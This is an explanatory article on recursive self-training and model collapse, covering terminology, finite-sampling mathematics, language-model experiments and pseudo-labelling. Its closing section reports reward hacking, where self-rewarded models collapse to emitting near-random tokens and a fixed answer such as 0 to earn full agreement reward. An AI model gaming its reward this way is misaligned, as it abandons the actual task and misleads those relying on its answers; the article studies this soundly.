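# Recursive self-training as a failure mode: degradation, error reinforcement and loss of grounding

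## What is recursive self-training, and when is it a failure?

Recursive self-training is training a machine-learning model on output from the model itself or an earlier version of it. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, because a model can write examples faster and more cheaply than people can. They also do it unintentionally when they collect training text from the web, which already contains output from earlier models. Data produced by a model, rather than by people or measurement, is called synthetic data. Since 2023, a series of papers has reported that repeated rounds of such training can degrade a model, a result usually called "model collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that the most alarming predictions rest on experimental conditions that poorly match how laboratories train models.

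### One turn of the loop

The models at issue are generative models, which produce text, images or sound. A generative model is a probability distribution, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the standard description of how such a model is trained and used. Real data come from an unknown distribution, and developers have a finite collection of samples (individual examples) from it. Training adjusts the model until its distribution is close to the unknown one, after which anyone can draw new samples from the model. A large language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

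Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. For language models, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9.

Suppose a developer trains a model on ten thousand bread recipes. Nearly all are for ordinary white or wholemeal loaves, but five are for a caraway rye from a single valley. Those five are in the tail of the distribution, meaning its rare cases. A model that has learned the collection well mostly writes recipes for ordinary loaves, and writes one for the rye about once in two thousand tries.

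*Context Collapse* (2026) describes the loop as two repeated operations, Fit and Sample. The developer fits model 0 to the human recipes, then samples ten thousand new recipes from it. Model 1 is trained only on those samples, model 2 only on samples from model 1, and so on. Each pass is one generation.

That is the purest version, and there are milder ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, wrote down a general rule for the distribution that supplies the next training set:

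$$D_{\text{next}} = a\,M + b\,D_{\text{last}} + c\,D_{\text{original}}$$

Here $M$ is the newly fitted model, $D_{\text{last}}$ is the distribution behind the previous generation's data, and $D_{\text{original}}$ is the distribution of the real data. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are non-negative and sum to 1. When $a = 1$, the developer discards everything except the newest model's output. This is the case their theorems cover, although one of their language-model experiments keeps a random 10 percent of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* objects that early studies largely assumed such replacement, when it is arguably more realistic to assume that data accumulate, with new texts added to the old ones.

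In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) sorted self-training loops by the real data each generation trains on. In the "fully synthetic loop", generations after the first get none. In the "synthetic augmentation loop", every generation reuses one fixed set of real data, and in the "fresh data loop", every generation also gets new real data. They also pointed out that people rarely sample from a model neutrally. Users keep the outputs they like or adjust a setting to get more typical ones, so the next training set is cleaner and less varied than an unbiased sample of the model's outputs would be.

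### What is supposed to go wrong

Researchers attribute three effects to the loop. Degradation is the loss of information about the original data, especially its rare cases. In the bread example, the recipes sampled from model 0 happen to include two caraway ryes instead of five, the next batch includes none, and no later model can learn that the bread exists. Error reinforcement means that a mistake becomes more probable because the model trains on its own mistaken output. Model 0 occasionally writes "tablespoon" of salt instead of "teaspoon", model 1 is trained on those recipes as correct examples, and the error becomes more common. Loss of grounding means that information from outside the model's current output does less to correct the model. Nobody in this loop bakes the bread, so a recipe for an inedible loaf counts the same as a recipe for a good one.

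"Grounding" has several meanings in AI. Here it means any corrective influence that does not reduce to copying the model's current distribution, as in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026). It can come from real data, an experiment, or a proof checker (a program that accepts or rejects a mathematical proof step by step).

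### How the loop arises

*Decision making via semi-supervised machine learning techniques* (2016) dates the first deliberate uses of self-training to 1965–1970, more than half a century before the present alarm about it. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) compared two machines for detecting an unknown pattern, one that learned from a teacher and one that used its own output in the teacher's place. Scudder found that the self-taught machine never converges to the best possible detector, as the taught machine does, but performs almost as well in any practical case.

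The method spread among people who build classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes how a developer trains a classifier on a few examples labelled by people, has it label some of the unlabelled ones, adds these "pseudo-labels" to the training set and retrains, repeating the process until no unlabelled examples remain. Users of the method have long recognised that a wrong pseudo-label can reinforce itself, and some versions withdraw a label when the classifier's confidence in it falls below a threshold. Self-training a spam filter differs from the bread loop in an important way, because the filter generates only labels for real emails, while a generative model generates the emails as well.

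According to Alemohammad and colleagues, developers of generative models choose synthetic data because it is convenient in fields where data are scarce, such as medicine and geophysics, because it protects private records, and because the largest models are exhausting the supply of real data. *It's All Training* (2026) even describes a fully synthetic recipe for training a language model.

Developers who train on web data can end up training recursively without choosing to. Alemohammad and colleagues searched LAION-5B, an image collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and found pictures from several earlier generators, including StyleGAN and DALL-E. Developers who train on such a collection are also training on model output, which may come from other developers' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines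 this unintended process, in which models from different developers learn from one another through shared data. The "self" in self-training is therefore used loosely here, to cover a whole population of models.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers is another route. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The model writes all the text, but the scores can come from elsewhere, and whether the training goes wrong depends heavily on their source. If the judge is a test suite that runs the model's code, a wrong program can fail even when the model was confident in it. If the model judges itself, the check is much weaker. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* warns that flawed self-assessment can reinforce incorrect beliefs, and it distinguishes this hazard from model collapse,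 which results from contaminated training data.

### Open and closed loops

Zenil and colleagues sort loops by a different question, namely what decides that a successor is any better than its predecessor. They distinguish three kinds:

- In a *closed distributional loop*, the current model generates the examples, and developers train the successor mainly to match them.
- In an *externally evaluated loop*, the model may still generate most of the material, but something independent of it does the selecting: a set of rules, a benchmark, a measurement.
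- In a *mechanism-seeking loop*, the system builds an explicit hypothesis about what produces the data, derives consequences that it could not simply replay from its training sample, and uses observation or formal checking to choose among rival hypotheses.

The bread models form a closed loop if each only imitates the one before it. If a baker tries every recipe and discards the failures, the loop is externally evaluated, even though the baker writes none of the recipes. The loop is mechanism-seeking if the system conjectures that yeast gives off gas more slowly in the cold, works out how long dough must stand in an unheated kitchen that no recipe mentions, and has somebody test the result.

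Zenil and colleagues consider a self-training loop closed *to the extent that* its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. The share of human-written data is a poor guide to how closed a loop is. A chess program can generate every game it trains on while the rules still determine who won. Conversely, they point out that a large body of real data corrects very little if it only repeats what the model already represents. Human involvement is also a poor guide, because a system that reads instruments and runs experiments unattended remains open to correction.

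That wording allows for degrees, as it needs to, because some training falls between closed and externally evaluated. One example is training against a judge model that learned from people's ratings. The judge brings in some outside information, but only what those people knew at the time, and the model under training may find wrong answers that the judge rates highly.

Zenil and colleagues developed the classification through conceptual analysis, without experiments, to argue that a model cannot make itself ever more intelligent merely by imitating its own output. The classification is still useful because it helps explain why some teams report severe degradation from synthetic data and others report none. Zenil and colleagues consider these results compatible because the teams studied different rules for getting from one generation to the next.

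### Failure by what standard?

Recursive self-training is a process, and whether it has failed is a separate judgement. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) calls the repeated cycle of generating text and fine-tuning on it "AI autophagy" (self-eating), and reserves "model collapse" for the case where the model's deviation along some chosen dimension grows over the iterations. Applying this definition requires choosing both the dimension and the baseline from which deviation is measured.

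Most papers measure degradation against the original data. They usually use the population risk, the model's expected loss over the whole distribution $P$ of real data, which Schaeffer and colleagues write as $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\ell(f_t(x))]$ for the model $f_t$ of generation $t$ and the loss $\ell$. Schaeffer and colleagues also consider the tail risk, the same average taken over rare data only. If a model handles the rye badly, its tail risk jumps, but its population risk may barely change because the rye is one recipe in two thousand. Alemohammad and colleagues saw a similar split with images of handwritten digits. When they sampled close to the model's typical output, the digits stayed realistic through ten generations, but their variety shrank until little more than one version of each digit was left.

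Judging a model against the facts can give a different result from judging it against the original data. If the original cookbook contains a recipe that never worked, a model that reproduces it faithfully does well against the data and poorly against the facts, and the reverse is true of a model that happens to forget it.

One can also compare a model with its predecessor, and here Zenil and colleagues offer a short calculation. Let $Q$ be the old model's distribution, and train a successor $R$ on unlimited samples from it with the logarithmic loss described above. The successor's average loss, $L(R)$, then splits into two parts:

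$$L(R) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R) + H(Q).$$

The term $H(Q)$, the entropy of the old model, does not depend on the successor. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $R$ differs from $Q$; it is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. So the best possible successor by this objective is an exact copy of the old model, including errors such as the tablespoons of salt. If chance makes the successor differ from the old model, nothing in the objective makes that change an improvement.

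The best-known experiment in the field can be judged very differently depending on the standard used. Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, and then fine-tuned successive generations on model output. They measured perplexity, an exponentiated average loss for which lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Schaeffer and colleagues read the preprint's curves as showing that perplexity in later generations rose, fell back and settled about 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level. Those later models were clearly worse than the first, but still far better than the model before any fine-tuning. Yet the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with an irrelevant list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

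The evidence from comparing the output with the first model is also mixed. Over the generations, more of the output was text to which the first model assigned high probability, but a small, growing share was text that model would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues called the whole result model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found at least eight senses of that term in the literature, and think the result fits some of them but not others.

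### Where the names come from

The term "Habsburg AI" came first. Making Science Public's *'Habsburg AI'* (2026) traces it to a February 2023 tweet by the academic Jathan Sadowski, who described a system so heavily trained on other models' output that it becomes "an inbred mutant, likely with exaggerated, grotesque features". The name alludes to the European dynasty, whose Spanish branch married within the family for generations and died out in 1700. News coverage such as The Star's *Inbred, gibberish or just Mad?* (2024) brought the term to a wider public.

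Alemohammad and colleagues, at Rice and Stanford universities, coined the term "model autophagy disorder". They chose it for its abbreviation, MAD, and for the analogy with mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. In Rice University's *Breaking MAD*, Richard Baraniuk, one of the team, called it a more apt term than "model collapse". Both terms present decay as the natural outcome, and Making Science Public criticizes the whole family of metaphors for presenting an engineering problem, which people might solve, as an inevitable decline.

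Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion*, a preprint posted in May of that year. They first called it "model dementia", but dropped that name after readers objected that it trivialised the illness. The new name resembles "mode collapse", an older term for the tendency of certain image generators to produce only a few kinds of picture. It can also be confused with other phenomena. Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from neural collapse, an often beneficial regularity inside trained classifiers, and from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new tasks. It also differs from data poisoning, which requires an attacker.

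In the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues distinguished early model collapse, in which a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare cases are, from late model collapse, in which it blurs separate clusters of the data together and ends up with a distribution that barely resembles the original. The version published in *Nature* in July 2024 kept the definition of the early stage but dropped the blurring from the late stage. Late collapse still meant that the distribution barely resembled the original, often with much less variety.

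## Why does a model lose information when it trains on its own samples?

Zenil and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited samples, the best possible successor to a model is identical to it, so no information is lost. If model 0 writes the caraway rye once in two thousand recipes, so do model 1 and model 50.

By the same reasoning, the models never get better. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) reports this result for OLMo-2, a family of open language models larger than the one in the best-known collapse experiment. Several rounds of further pretraining on self-generated text improved neither perplexity nor performance on other tasks at any model size tested.

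If exact copying preserves everything, then any information that goes missing does so because the copying is inexact.

### Where the copying goes wrong

Shumailov and colleagues list three sources of error and regard finite sampling as the main one. A developer can draw only a finite number of samples from a model, and the next model cannot learn what those samples leave out. This error shrinks as the number of samples grows and would vanish if the number were infinite.

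Limited capacity is another source of error, because sometimes no setting of a model's parameters matches the data. Suppose that baking times cluster around 12 minutes for rolls and 45 minutes for loaves, but the model can only represent a single bell-shaped curve. Its best fit peaks near half an hour, which is wrong for both, and more data will not help. On its own, this error occurs only once. Model 1 trains on samples from a single bell-shaped curve, which it can represent exactly, so the original error persists without growing.

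The remaining source of error is imperfect optimisation. The training procedure may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a model of sufficient capacity. Shumailov and colleagues cite the structural bias of stochastic gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a model in many small steps) and the choice of training objective as examples. Unlike limited capacity, such a bias can act again in every generation.

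*A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) shows how a fitting method's own bias can accumulate. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve, called a kernel, on every data point and adds the curves together. Sampling from the result means picking a data point at random and shifting it by a random amount. Borji started with data from two bell curves and a flat stretch, fitted the data with a kernel 0.5 wide, drew 30,000 new points and repeated the process. After thirty rounds, the separate features had merged into one broad hump.

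Each round adds the variance of the nudge, $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so thirty rounds add 7.5, which is more than enough to fill the gaps between the original clumps. With 30,000 points a round, finite sampling contributes little. The distribution widens here, whereas in most accounts of model collapse it narrows. Borji suggests that the collapse may be unavoidable, but the widening comes from using a kernel of fixed width, and another fitting method would distort the data differently.

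*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It derives a lower bound on the discrepancy that one generation of training introduces and tracks that discrepancy through later generations. The analysis covers loops in which every round includes some fresh real data.

The sources of error also interact. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a more flexible model may offset sampling noise, or may fit the noise and increase the error. An overfitted model can assign high probability to regions where it saw no data. Samples from those regions then enter the next training set with nothing to distinguish them from the others.

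### What finite sampling does to rare things

To see the effect of sampling by itself, suppose a model is just a table of frequencies in which item $i$ has share $q_i$. The developer draws $N$ items according to those shares, and the frequencies in the sample become the next table. This model has no capacity limits or optimisation errors.

Zenil and colleagues measure diversity in this setting by

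$$V = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2,$$

which is the probability that two independent draws from the table give different items. One can work out what happens to $V$ without much algebra. Take two random draws from the new table. Each is a copy of one of the $N$ samples that made the table. With probability $1/N$ they are copies of the same sample, so they must be alike. Otherwise they are copies of two separate draws from the old table, and they differ with probability $V$. The expected diversity is therefore

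$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{next}}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) V.$$

With $N = 100$, expected diversity falls by one percent a generation and halves in about 69 generations. With $N = 10{,}000$, as in the bread example, halving takes about 6,900 generations, more than any developer is likely to run.

Rare items disappear much sooner. An item with share $q$ is missing from all $N$ draws with probability $(1-q)^N$. For an item that makes up 1 percent of the data, the probability of being missing from 100 draws is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If it is missing, its share in the new table is zero, and it can never be drawn again.

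The expected share of every item, however rare, stays the same from one generation to the next. In some runs the 1 percent item is lost, and in others it becomes common enough to balance the average. Information disappears because an item that reaches zero cannot return, whereas one that drifts from 1 percent to 3 percent may drift back. If $N$ stays fixed, the process ends with a single surviving item. As Shumailov and colleagues note, the chance that a given item is the survivor equals its original share, which is one in two thousand for the caraway rye.

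*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves this pattern in general form. The samples' average behaviour stays the same, but the results vary increasingly from run to run. When each generation resamples a fixed number of items with no outside data, collapse occurs after a finite but random number of rounds.

How long does a rare item last? Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the answer depends mainly on how many times the item occurred in the original data. If it occurred $c$ times, the probability that it survives $k$ rounds of resampling is at least

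$$1 - e^{-c\,g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}.$$

$g_k$ lies between $1/k$ and $3/k$, and the formula is close to exact for rare items. The rye, with five recipes, has less than a 1 percent chance of vanishing in the first round, but about a 42 percent chance of vanishing by the tenth. The chance of vanishing by the tenth round is 84 percent for a bread with one recipe and well under 0.1 percent for a bread with fifty.

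Suresh and colleagues conclude that relatively frequent words and phrases should survive a very large number of rounds. They tested their bounds on simple language models that count short word sequences. The models were trained on Wikipedia text and generated a million tokens per generation, and the bounds fitted well.

The result of the formula depends almost entirely on the count, not on the total size of the collection. A developer who gathers ten million recipes instead of ten thousand will probably find more copies of the caraway rye, which makes it safer. But the larger collection will also contain thousands of more obscure breads that occur only five times each, and those are just as vulnerable as the rye was.

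*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) finds that exact counting captures losses in the tail that smooth, Gaussian approximations miss. In a smooth approximation, a share can shrink to almost nothing and recover, whereas an actual count of recipes reaches zero and stays there.

### A bell curve fitted again and again

The usual test case for continuous quantities, such as baking times, is the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. It is completely described by its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the values spread. Suppose the baking times of loaves follow a Gaussian. The developer samples $n$ baking times, calculates their mean and variance with the standard unbiased formulas, samples $n$ new times from the fitted curve, and repeats.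 Since the model can represent the data perfectly, finite sampling is again the only source of error.

The mean wanders. An average of $n$ draws misses the mean of its own curve by a random amount with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance fitted in generation $t$. Nothing pulls the next estimate back towards the original value, so the misses accumulate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_t - \mu)^2\big] = \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

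With 100 samples per generation, the root-mean-square error reaches one standard deviation after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training in general as a random walk through the space of a model's parameters. Larger samples make the steps shorter, and with infinite samples the parameters would not move.

Each generation multiplies the fitted variance by a random factor whose average is 1, so the expected variance stays at $\sigma^2$, but in almost every individual run the variance goes to zero. The same thing happens in a coin-toss bet that multiplies the stake by 1.5 for heads and by 0.5 for tails. The average factor is 1, but one head and one tail leave three quarters of the stake. Over a long series of tosses, nearly every gambler loses almost everything, while a few win enough to keep the average unchanged.

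For the bell curve, the logarithm of the variance falls by about $1/(n-1)$ per generation on average. With 100 samples, the typical variance therefore halves in about 69 generations, as diversity does in the frequency table. Suresh and colleagues proved that the number of generations needed for the spread to become negligible grows at most linearly with $n$. They see this as good news because $n$ is very large in practice. With millions of samples per generation, the complete loss of variance is indeed a remote prospect, but rare items can start to disappear in the first generation.

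Shumailov and colleagues proved two things about this process in their *Nature* paper: the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected squared distance from the original distribution goes to infinity. The distance in question, the Wasserstein-2 distance, measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves its square is

$$W_2^2 = (\mu_t - \mu)^2 + (\sigma_t - \sigma)^2.$$

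It is tempting to assume that the vanishing variance is what drives the distance to infinity, but it cannot be. The expected value of the second term is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_t - \sigma)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] - 2\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t] + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2 - 2\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t].$$

The expected variance stays at $\sigma^2$ while the expected standard deviation falls to zero, so the whole term rises from zero towards a limit of $2\sigma^2$. Only the term for the drift of the mean, $t\sigma^2/n$, can grow without limit.

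Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point about the mean, but they mistakenly give the limit of the variance term as zero. A limit of zero would mean that the fitted spread matched the original, but in almost every run the fitted spread disappears and the term equals $\sigma^2$. Rare runs with enormous variance add another $\sigma^2$ to the average, so the correct limit is $2\sigma^2$. The paper's conclusion still holds, because a bounded term cannot explain an unbounded distance.

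The infinite limit is an average that rare runs dominate. In a typical run the variance shrinks, so the mean moves in smaller steps and eventually settles. *Context Collapse* proves that the distance in any single run converges to a finite value with probability 1, and concludes that collapse, in the sense of a diverging risk, almost surely does not happen. Suresh and colleagues simulate 25 runs with 100 samples per generation. The standard deviation tends to zero in all of them, while the means settle at different values. Even though the distance stays finite, the final model gives every loaf the same baking time, which is probably wrong.

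Drawing more samples in each generation slows the loss of information, and drawing enough can keep the error limited. Shumailov and colleagues calculated in their preprint that the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations for the expected distance to remain finite. If a developer starts with 100 samples and doubles the number every generation, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds $0.02\sigma^2$, but after twenty generations the developer is drawing about a hundred million samples.

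Over the few generations that anyone would actually run, both the mean and the variance matter. Borji gives the expected squared distance in early generations as

$$\mathbb{E}[W_2^2] \approx \frac{3}{2}\,\frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The mean contributes two thirds of this and the spread one third. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, finds instead that drift in the mean and contraction of the variance contribute equally to the loss of information. The results are compatible because they use different measures. Each part contributes about $t/(2n)$ to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the fitted curve in the early generations. The workshop paper also finds that having to estimate the variance doubles the rate of degradation compared with knowing it in advance, as expected if half the loss comes from the variance. It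 proves that no other way of estimating the parameters can fundamentally improve on this rate.

The same paper calls contraction a "silent killer" because it can proceed without any obvious shift in the data. Some evidence from language models supports this. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) tracked predictive entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when the model concentrates it on a few. In recursively trained small models, entropy fell well before the standard validation measures got worse.

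### From toy cases to language models

Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained two kinds of small generative model on their own samples before turning to language models. They fitted a mixture of two bell curves to data with two clusters, sampling a thousand points each generation. By generation 50 the fitted shape clearly differed from the original, and by generation 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a point. They also trained a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into images, on handwritten digits. After twenty generations its images looked like a blend of all the digits. They present these cases as evidence that imperfect fitting adds to the damage from sampling.

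In the *Nature* experiment with OPT-125m, the researchers cut wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, into blocks of 64 tokens. After fine-tuning a model, they gave it every block of the original training text and had it write the next 64 tokens. These continuations formed an artificial data set the same size as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They ran the whole chain five times.

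In the main version, training lasted five epochs (passes through the data) and later generations saw none of the original text. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34, and Shumailov and colleagues report that later generations did worse by 20 to 28 points. In the other version, training lasted ten epochs and each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original data, and the degradation was only minor. The difference shows roughly in the preprint's plots, where the perplexity axis runs to about 60 for the first version and about 42 for the second. Because the two versions also differ in the number of epochs, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the real data.

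The design differs from the toy cases in several ways. The models wrote their continuations by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at every step and returns one of the best. Beam search favours likely text, so it can discard variety that random sampling would have preserved. The prompts counteract this loss because every artificial block continues a passage of real Wikipedia text, so some human information influences each generation even when the training set contains none. Every model was also fine-tuned from a pretrained one, which limits how far it can move from that starting point.

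Much of the output was repetitive, as in the list of jackrabbits, so Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition alone explained the result. They reran the experiment with a penalty for repetition. The models then produced less probable continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. Repetition was evidently not the whole problem, although the penalty introduced its own distortion.

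We cannot tell from the *Nature* experiment how much of the damage comes from finite sampling, because beam search, prompts and pretraining were all acting at once. Le (2026) tested this more directly in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* Le started with trigram models, which predict the next word from the previous two, because we can count exactly what they have learned. The texts were Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks sampled from the model before it. Each run lasted twelve generations, and there were five runs per condition. In some conditions, Le replaced part of the sampled text with fresh sentences from the book.

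Le then compared the results with neutral drift, a model from population genetics that describes how the frequencies of genetic variants change by chance alone. Applied here, it leaves out the language model. Like the frequency table from earlier, it draws the words of the next training set at random according to the word counts of the current one, but it also adds the fresh sentences where there are any. It has no parameters that could be adjusted to improve the fit.

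Le measured rare-word coverage, the share of words outside the thousand most frequent that are present in a training set, relative to generation 0. The table gives the coverage in the final generation, which is the twelfth for the trigram models and the tenth for OPT-125m.

| Fresh human text | Trigram (Darwin), observed | Trigram (Darwin), predicted by drift | OPT-125m, observed | OPT-125m, perplexity |
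|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 102 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 68 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 56 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 52 |

The prediction fits the trigram models closely, with a largest error in coverage of 0.028 across all conditions, both books and every generation. Without fresh text, the models lost four fifths of the rare words in Darwin, and their perplexity on human text grew by a factor of 7.7. A sample from the last generation reads "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

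The fresh text does more than its share suggests. When it made up 10 percent of each Darwin training set, it contained only 15 percent of the rare words on its own, yet coverage held at 49 percent. A word that arrives in a fresh sentence can survive several rounds of copying before chance removes it, and by then another sentence may have brought it back. (In these runs each training set replaced the last. When Le kept all the earlier ones, no rare words were lost.)

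The close agreement with the prediction has limited significance. A trigram model is little more than a table of counts, so it has few ways to lose words except through sampling. The prediction also covers only which words survive, not whether they come in a sensible order.

Neural networks can also lose words by misspelling them. Le trained a small character-level transformer, which writes one character at a time, on 60,000 characters of Darwin. After six generations without fresh text, coverage had fallen to 4 percent. Most of the loss came early, because the network misspelled most rare words in its first generation. This failure of fitting did far more damage than randomly omitting whole words would have done.

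### Why the pretrained model kept more than predicted

Le's version of the OPT-125m experiment removed two complications in the *Nature* design. The models sampled at random instead of using beam search, and they began from a bare start marker, so no human text could enter through the prompts. Each generation again started from the original pretrained weights and trained on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens. Without fresh text, perplexity rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations.

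Here the drift model first overestimated and then underestimated how many rare words OPT-125m would keep. At the first copy, OPT-125m kept 75 percent of them, slightly fewer than the predicted 78 percent. By the tenth generation it still had 59 percent, although the drift model predicted 33 percent. The final predictions were much more accurate when fresh text was included, within 1 percentage point with 30 percent fresh text and within 4 points with 50 percent.

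We would expect an imperfect fit to produce a shortfall at the first copy. The later surplus must mean that rare words were returning from somewhere, and Le identifies the pretrained weights as the obvious candidate. In the frequency table, a word that is missing from one training set has a probability of zero afterwards. OPT-125m, however, had already learned a large vocabulary from human text before the loop began, and the loop could not erode the pretrained weights because Le restored them in every generation. A word may be absent from the training data of generation 4, but the next model starts from weights that still give it some probability, and it has many chances to reappear among 256,000 newly sampled tokens.

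Le tested the idea by comparing chains in which each model restarted from the pretrained weights with chains in which each model inherited the previous model's weights. The text came from abstracts of language-technology papers written after OPT's pretraining, and 30 percent of each training set was fresh. Le measured each model's extra loss on held-out human text, compared with a model trained only on fresh text. In the restarting chains, the extra loss was 0.48 per rare word and 0.21 per frequent word, and it levelled off by the later generations. In the inheriting chains, it was 0.83 per rare word and still rising.

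This supports Le's explanation, but it does not show how much of the gap between 59 and 33 percent the weights account for, because the chains had fresh text and the test measured how well the models predicted rare words, not how many appeared in their output. The models in the *Nature* chain were also fine-tuned from pretrained ones, so they had the same reserve, which may be one reason the damage there levelled off.

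A reserve of text can protect only the information it contains. In another experiment, Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each a home city, which no pretrained model could know. With 30 percent fresh text, the restarting chains answered 19 percent of questions about these people correctly. The inheriting chains answered 65 percent correctly, compared with 55 percent for models trained entirely on fresh text, because each generation started from the previous one's weights and added to what it had learned. The advantage narrowed when Le let the people move, because the inherited weights also preserved their old home cities.

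## How do a model's errors and biases become stronger?

Finite sampling does not change the expected share of any item, so it does not make mistakes more common on average. A mistake reliably becomes more common only if something else favours it.

Suppose some feature of the training raises the odds of the mistaken tablespoon of salt by 10 percent in every generation. The mistake then spreads from one recipe in a hundred to half of all recipes in about 48 generations. Drawing more samples would make this rise more predictable by reducing the random variation between runs, but it wouldn't change the 10 percent increase.

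A model's errors and biases can become stronger when developers choose training data by letting the model itself judge which outputs are correct. They can also become stronger when the model being trained has a built-in preference that shapes whatever it learns.

### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

When a model selects its own training labels, rounding its predictions turns weak preferences into strong ones. Suppose a spam filter gives a legitimate email a 60 percent chance of being spam, and the developer rounds this up to the label "spam" and trains the filter on it. With the usual logarithmic loss, a training step changes the filter's score for the email in proportion to the gap between label and prediction. The gap here is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the score rises and the error gets worse. If the developer had used the unrounded 0.6 as the target, the gap would be zero and the score would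 not change, in line with Zenil and colleagues' result that the best imitation of a model is an exact copy.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that in naive pseudo-labelling, an image classifier trained on its own predicted labels overfits to the incorrect ones, an effect known as confirmation bias. Even with soft labels, which keep the classifier's probabilities instead of rounding them, they needed other remedies, including training on blends of two images and their labels and guaranteeing a minimum number of human-labelled images in every batch. With these remedies, pseudo-labelling matched or beat the best rival methods on several standard image collections.

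The bias is worse when human labels are scarce. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measured it by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, which was lower when there were fewer human labels. Much of the damage probably happens early, since better initial pseudo-labels led to a better final classifier.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Since 2025, several teams have used a similar method to improve the reasoning of language models without an answer key. In *TTRL* (2025), short for "test-time reinforcement learning", the model answers each question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Only answers that match this label receive a reward. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

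*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which this method raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, from 66.4 to 85.2 percent on 500 competition problems. Both scores use a majority vote over 64 answers per problem.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied what happens when such training continues. They used the same model, with 16 questions per training step and 32 answers per question, and tested it on competition problems outside the training sets. With each of the three training sets, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. With two of them, it matched the peak accuracy from the same kind of training with true answers.

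On DAPO, the remaining and harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on the true answers kept improving the model. The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. By then, the model was responding to every question with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer. Training on one of the easier sets ended the same way after more than two passes through the data.

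A model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, because the reward measures only agreement among its answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an example. After 846 steps of training on science questions, a small Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's other attempts at these questions had also ended in 0.

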